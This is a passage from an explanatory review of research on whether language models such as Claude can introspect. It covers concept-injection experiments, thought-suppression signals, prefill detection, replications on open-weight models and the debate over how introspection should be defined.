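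When the model failed to suppress a thought, the J-space often contained words associated with failure. Gurnee and colleagues told the model not to think about each of 40 concepts while it copied a sentence. "Damn" appeared in the J-space in 82% of trials, and words beginning with "fail" in 93%. In the base model, the figures were 30% and 17%. Neither appeared when they told the model to think about the concept. This could be a sign that the model monitors its own thoughts, which would come closer to metacognitive representation than anything in Lindsey's control experiment. But Gurnee and colleagues call this interpretation speculative, because they have not shown that the words result from the failure and not from the instruction alone.

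They found a similar signal with prefilled answers. They asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between options such as improving animal welfare and keeping food cheap, then prefilled the option it had rejected. The word "BUT" appeared strongly in the J-space immediately after the prefill, yet in 88% of cases the model still argued for the prefilled option. A model can represent a conflict with words it did not choose without showing it in its answer, so an experiment that relies on the model's answers would not detect the conflict.

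Anthropic invited outside researchers to respond to the work and published their replies as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). One of them, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, was surprised that telling a model to think about something has a stronger effect than telling it not to, and had no good explanation. His team repeated the thought-control experiment on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model, with what he calls moderate success.

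In the same collection, Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long ask whether the representations that Claude can report and change belong to a single system. They accept that such representations exist, but say each might become available through its own mechanism and have little influence on the others. Even then, the J-lens would find them all, because they all affect what the model says. Butlin and his colleagues see some signs of a unified system but want more evidence.

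Lindsey's experiments leave this open too. He says the most prosaic explanation of his results is a collection of separate circuits, each with a narrow function. Detecting prefills has a different best layer, which fits that explanation but doesn't rule out a shared system. In Sonnet 4.5, the J-space holds meaningful content from a little over a third of the way through the model almost to the end. If Opus 4.1 is similar, both of its best layers fall within that range.

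## Do the results show introspection or something simpler?

Lindsey acknowledges that he used only one or a few prompts for each experiment and did not establish the mechanism behind any of his results. He also notes that the intervention is unnatural, that the meaning of the concept vectors is uncertain, and that the Claude models differ in many ways.

Other researchers have since tried more prompts and looked for mechanisms, but mostly in open-weight models, because outsiders cannot inject concepts into Claude. Tests on open-weight models can show that a simpler process produces similar behaviour, but not that the same process operates in Claude. Anthropic later ran an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, reported in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, but it gives no detection rate to compare with the 20% for Opus 4 and 4.1, because the researchers prefilled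 the model's response with the claim that it had detected a thought.

### A push towards "yes"

Lindsey's control questions showed no sign that injection makes Opus 4.1 say yes to everything. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) found in *Detecting the Disturbance* that injection has roughly that effect on the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. They injected a concept while the model read a sentence, asked whether it had detected a thought there, and compared its scores for "YES" and "NO" before it answered. The difference between the two scores is the log odds of "YES" over "NO". Without injection it was −3.96, or about 52 to 1 in favour of no.

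The strongest injection at the earliest layer raised the difference by 3.19 for the question about thoughts and by 3.22 for factual questions like Lindsey's. The two increases were almost identical at all 40 combinations of layer and strength, so the researchers found no effect specific to the question about thoughts.

Without that comparison, the model would have seemed to detect injections with 97% accuracy. Hahami and colleagues calculated this figure after subtracting the model's usual preference for no. With that preference included, the strongest injection brings the difference to −0.77, so on average the model still favoured no by about 2 to 1. Opus 4.1, by contrast, said yes to the question about thoughts, and injection did not make it say yes to the others. The Llama result is therefore more a warning about the method than an explanation of Claude's answers, and Hahami and colleagues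 acknowledge that detection may require a larger model. *Introspection or entropy?* describes a similar control on open-weight models and concludes that they do not meet its conditions for introspection either.

Hahami and colleagues then gave Llama two tasks that a push towards "yes" cannot solve. In the first, they listed ten sentences, injected a concept over one of them and asked which it was. The model was right up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. In the second, they injected a concept over two sentences at different strengths, and the model picked the stronger injection up to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Both abilities depended on injecting the concept in the first few of the model's 32 layers and disappeared by about the tenth. A commenter on *skepticism about introspection in llms*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ran a similar test with five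 sentences, found that larger models did better, and argued that success must imply genuine access to internal states.

The model needs some access to its activations, since the text is the same whichever sentence receives the injection. But it already knows from the question that one sentence is different. Later tokens might simply attend more to the sentence with disturbed activations, and the model could then give that sentence's number. It doesn't have to judge whether anything unusual has happened, which Lindsey's experiment does require.

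Larger open-weight models come closer to Claude's behaviour. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated Lindsey's main experiment on Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B with 821 concepts. At the best layer, Qwen claimed to detect a thought in 54% of its coherent replies and Llama in 32%. Neither did so in the control trials, but Qwen had only 30 of these and Llama only 50.

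Injection had little effect on the models' answers to plain factual questions, but it did affect their answers to questions worded like the experiment's. At many layers, the models said yes as often when asked whether *another* model had received an injected thought as when asked about their own thoughts. Even at a setting that passed this check, Qwen said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. It also said yes in 16% of coherent replies when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow.

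At those better settings, Qwen still said yes most often to the question about its own thoughts, so Lederman and Mahowald conclude that it detects something. But some of those yes answers came from a bias that appears only with this kind of wording. Lindsey's twenty control questions might have missed such a bias in Opus 4.1, because he did not word them like the question in the experiment.

### Noticing a thought without knowing its content

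Lederman and Mahowald argue that the models detect that something is wrong without detecting what it is. Their main evidence is the models' wrong guesses. Of the 4,733 wrong concepts that Qwen named, 75% were "apple". Llama's most common wrong answer was also "apple", at 21%, and Lindsey had seen the same word in false alarms from the helpful-only Opus 4. The wrong guesses were unrelated to the injected concept and tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things. If a model had partial access to an injected thought about the ocean, its wrong guesses should tend towards related words, such as ships.

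On this account, a model names the concept correctly because the vector keeps making that word more likely while the model writes. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, Qwen named the concept far less often, while its detection rate fell much less. Correct names also tended to come later in the reply than wrong ones, perhaps because the vector's effect took time to outweigh the default guess.

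In another test, they prefilled the model's first reply with the concept, such as "Bread", instead of Lindsey's "Ok". This helped the models name the concept more than it helped them detect it. At one layer, Qwen's rate of correct names rose from 6% to 24%, while its largest gain in detection at any layer was 11 percentage points. The prefilled word caused no false positives when there was no injection, so the models were not simply reacting to an odd word in the transcript.

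If Claude works the same way, Lindsey's rule that a successful reply must name the concept adds little evidence of introspection, because the injection itself supplies the name. The evidence would then depend on Claude answering "yes" when asked whether it detects an injected thought.

### Telling an injection from a suggestive prompt

A model's "yes" could mean either "someone altered my activations" or "something about this trial is odd", because in Lindsey's experiment both are true on exactly the same trials. To separate the two, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added trials with no injection whose prompts began with lines such as "You are obsessed with sushi" and "You can't stop thinking about sushi". They then gave the usual explanation and asked whether there had been an injection. The table shows how often three of their models said yes.

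| Model | Nothing done | Concept injected | Concept only in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0% | 10.9% | 48.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.6% | 35.8% | 32.9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0% | 0% | 3.8% |

Qwen2.5 72B almost never reported an injection, so its low rate in the last column means little. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern best, with few false positives and a fair rate of detection. But they too reported injections in many of the prompt-only trials.

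This isn't necessarily a failure of introspection. If a model reads that it can't stop thinking about sushi and must then choose between "injected thought" and "nothing", it could reasonably choose "injected thought". Singh and colleagues therefore ran a version with a third option, that someone had manipulated the prompt. The models still did not reliably distinguish prompt manipulation from thought injection.

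They did not fail completely. With one wording, Llama 3.1 70B answered "injection" on 40% of trials with a real injection and 17% of prompt-only trials. It called 38% of the real injections "prompt manipulation". Its answers therefore depended partly on what had happened, although with the researchers' main wording it did little better than chance.

The choice of layer may also have made the task harder. Singh and colleagues used the layer where each model detected injections most accurately, which for Llama 3.1 70B was layer 2 of 80. An injection at layer 2 passes through almost the whole model, much as unusual text would. An injection two thirds of the way through, where Opus 4.1 did best, might be easier to tell apart from text.

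Singh and colleagues argue that success in Lindsey's two-way test cannot by itself establish introspection, because a general sensitivity to odd inputs would produce the same answers. They do not conclude that models lack introspection. They accept that a system could monitor its own thoughts without knowing where they came from, as people often do with a tune stuck in their head.

### What happens inside the models

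In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Uzay Macar, Lindsey and their colleagues looked for the mechanism in open-weight models, mainly Gemma 3 27B. They first tried seven prompts, to address the worry that too few had been tested. Gemma and Qwen3-235B still detected some injections, with no false positives, when the prompt said that injections were rare. They also did so when the prompt promised a reward for detection but a penalty for mentioning any concept, which is further evidence that the models do not say yes just to be able to mention the concept. Prompts that left out the explanation, or described what an injection might feel like, produced more false positives and fewer detections.

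They then tested whether detection could come from a single direction in activation space that promotes "yes". If it did, injecting a vector and injecting its opposite could not both work. The researchers took pairs of concepts that Gemma detected easily and injected the difference between the two vectors, then the opposite of that difference. Gemma detected both injections in 23% of pairs. A single direction accounted for a good part of the variation between concepts, but not all of it.

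They describe a two-stage mechanism. Soon after the injection, "evidence carrier" features (patterns in the activations that researchers can isolate) respond to the disturbance, more strongly as it grows. Different concepts activate different carriers. The carriers then suppress a common set of "gate" features in later layers. Without this suppression, the gate features make the model answer "No". Naming the concept depends on a largely separate mechanism in even later layers, which fits Lederman and Mahowald's view that detection and identification are different processes.

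The base version of Gemma has no such circuit. It claimed to detect a thought about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. To see when the ability appears, the researchers tested OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers have released a copy from each stage of training. Training it to imitate example answers did not produce the ability. It appeared with preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers to favour the better one. In small training runs, the better answers alone were not enough, which suggests that the comparison between answers is the cause. The subject matter made little difference, so detection seems to be a by-product of learning to prefer some answers over others, though it is still unclear why.

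Post-training also seems to hide some of the ability, perhaps because it teaches models to deny having thoughts. When Macar and his colleagues weakened Gemma's tendency to refuse, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false positives rose from 0% to 7.3%. A "no" from the model also became better evidence that no thought had been injected. If thoughts are injected on half the trials, the chance that one was present despite a "no" is 47% for the ordinary model and 28% for the altered one.

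A different experiment also points to a hidden signal. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while it processed one exchange, then stopped the injection before asking whether a concept had been injected. The model could detect the concept only through stored activations from the earlier exchange. By default, the probability of "yes" after an injection was 0.3%. It rose to 39.9% when the prompt included the abstract of Lindsey's paper and a document explaining how a model might access its earlier states. With the same prompt but no injection, it was 0.8%.

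The "yes" was much stronger a few layers before the end of the model than in its final output. Lederman and Mahowald found a similar pattern in the larger models they tested. When these models denied detecting anything, the odds of "yes" in the middle layers were often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection. Injection lowered those odds on ordinary questions whose answer is no.

It is less clear what the document did for Qwen. A vague question about whether some concept seemed especially salient worked even better when the researchers padded the prompt with meaningless filler text. Falsely telling the model that they had retrained it towards a concept worked about as well as telling it the truth, so it did not seem to know what kind of intervention they had used. Injection also shifted its answers to confusing factual questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 26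 percentage points. Some of the effect may therefore be a general shift in how the model answers questions it is unsure about.

The same model can pass one test and fail another, depending on the prompt and the measure. Qwen2.5 72B never reported a real injection in Singh and colleagues' two-way test. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues gave it their explanatory document, measured its probabilities directly, and found an accuracy of 89%. But the same document cut Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 75% to 38%.

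Models can also be trained to detect injections. Singh and colleagues report that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained by Joshua Fonseca Rivera and David Demitri Africa detected 95.5% of them with no false positives. But such training may give a model a mechanism that ordinary models lack.

### Disputes about fact and about the word

Some of these disagreements are about what the models do. Lederman and Mahowald think the models detect that something is unusual but not which concept was injected. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that Qwen could pick some injected concepts from a list of nine. It chose "programming" correctly almost every time but never picked "cats" or "bread". Lederman and Mahowald reply that injecting a concept makes the model more likely to produce it anyway, so a correct choice doesn't necessarily mean that the model recognised it. Better experiments could resolve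 this disagreement.

Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same results, because philosophers and psychologists have not settled what introspection is in people. Some think it is closely related to consciousness, while others call it an elaborate illusion, as Ben Brubaker writes in Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026).

Singh and colleagues use a demanding definition of introspection. They first require that a report depend on internal states in a way that the input alone cannot explain. Lindsey's experiment meets this condition by design. Two other studies they re-examined did not meet it, because simple classifiers given only the input did as well as the models. They also require something close to Lindsey's fourth criterion, metacognitive representation. A program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever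 a vector exceeds a certain length could meet his other three criteria without having any representation of its own state.

The circuit in Gemma is more elaborate than a length check, since it responds to many different directions. Still, it switches off a default "no" when the activations are unusual, and someone using Singh and colleagues' definition could accept every detail of this and not call it introspection. Lederman and Mahowald do call it introspection. They compare it to psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's influential account of human introspection, in which people notice that something has happened in their minds and then make up an explanation. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also use the word, but claim only that the model can report an intervention, not that it monitors its own thinking.

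Derek Shiller called Lindsey's follow-up control decent evidence in 2025 but was more sceptical a year later. In *LLM Introspection* (Shiller 2026), he reran existing experiments on a wide range of models and tested how much of the results he could explain without introspection. He also examined how much models' training to deny having mental states affects their answers. He calls the current results "fairly messy" and concludes that other factors can produce much of the appearance of introspection, which generally weakens the case for it.

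Shiller's conclusion depends partly on his assumption that nobody should take introspection for granted as a likely product of current training. Given that assumption, a simpler explanation that covers most of the results counts heavily against introspection. A reader who already thought introspection likely would have less reason to change their mind. Shiller also says that definitive conclusions are out of reach, because outsiders cannot test the models most likely to have the ability. Since he can explain similar behaviour in open-weight models, he thinks it is now up to researchers with access to those other models to show that they are different.
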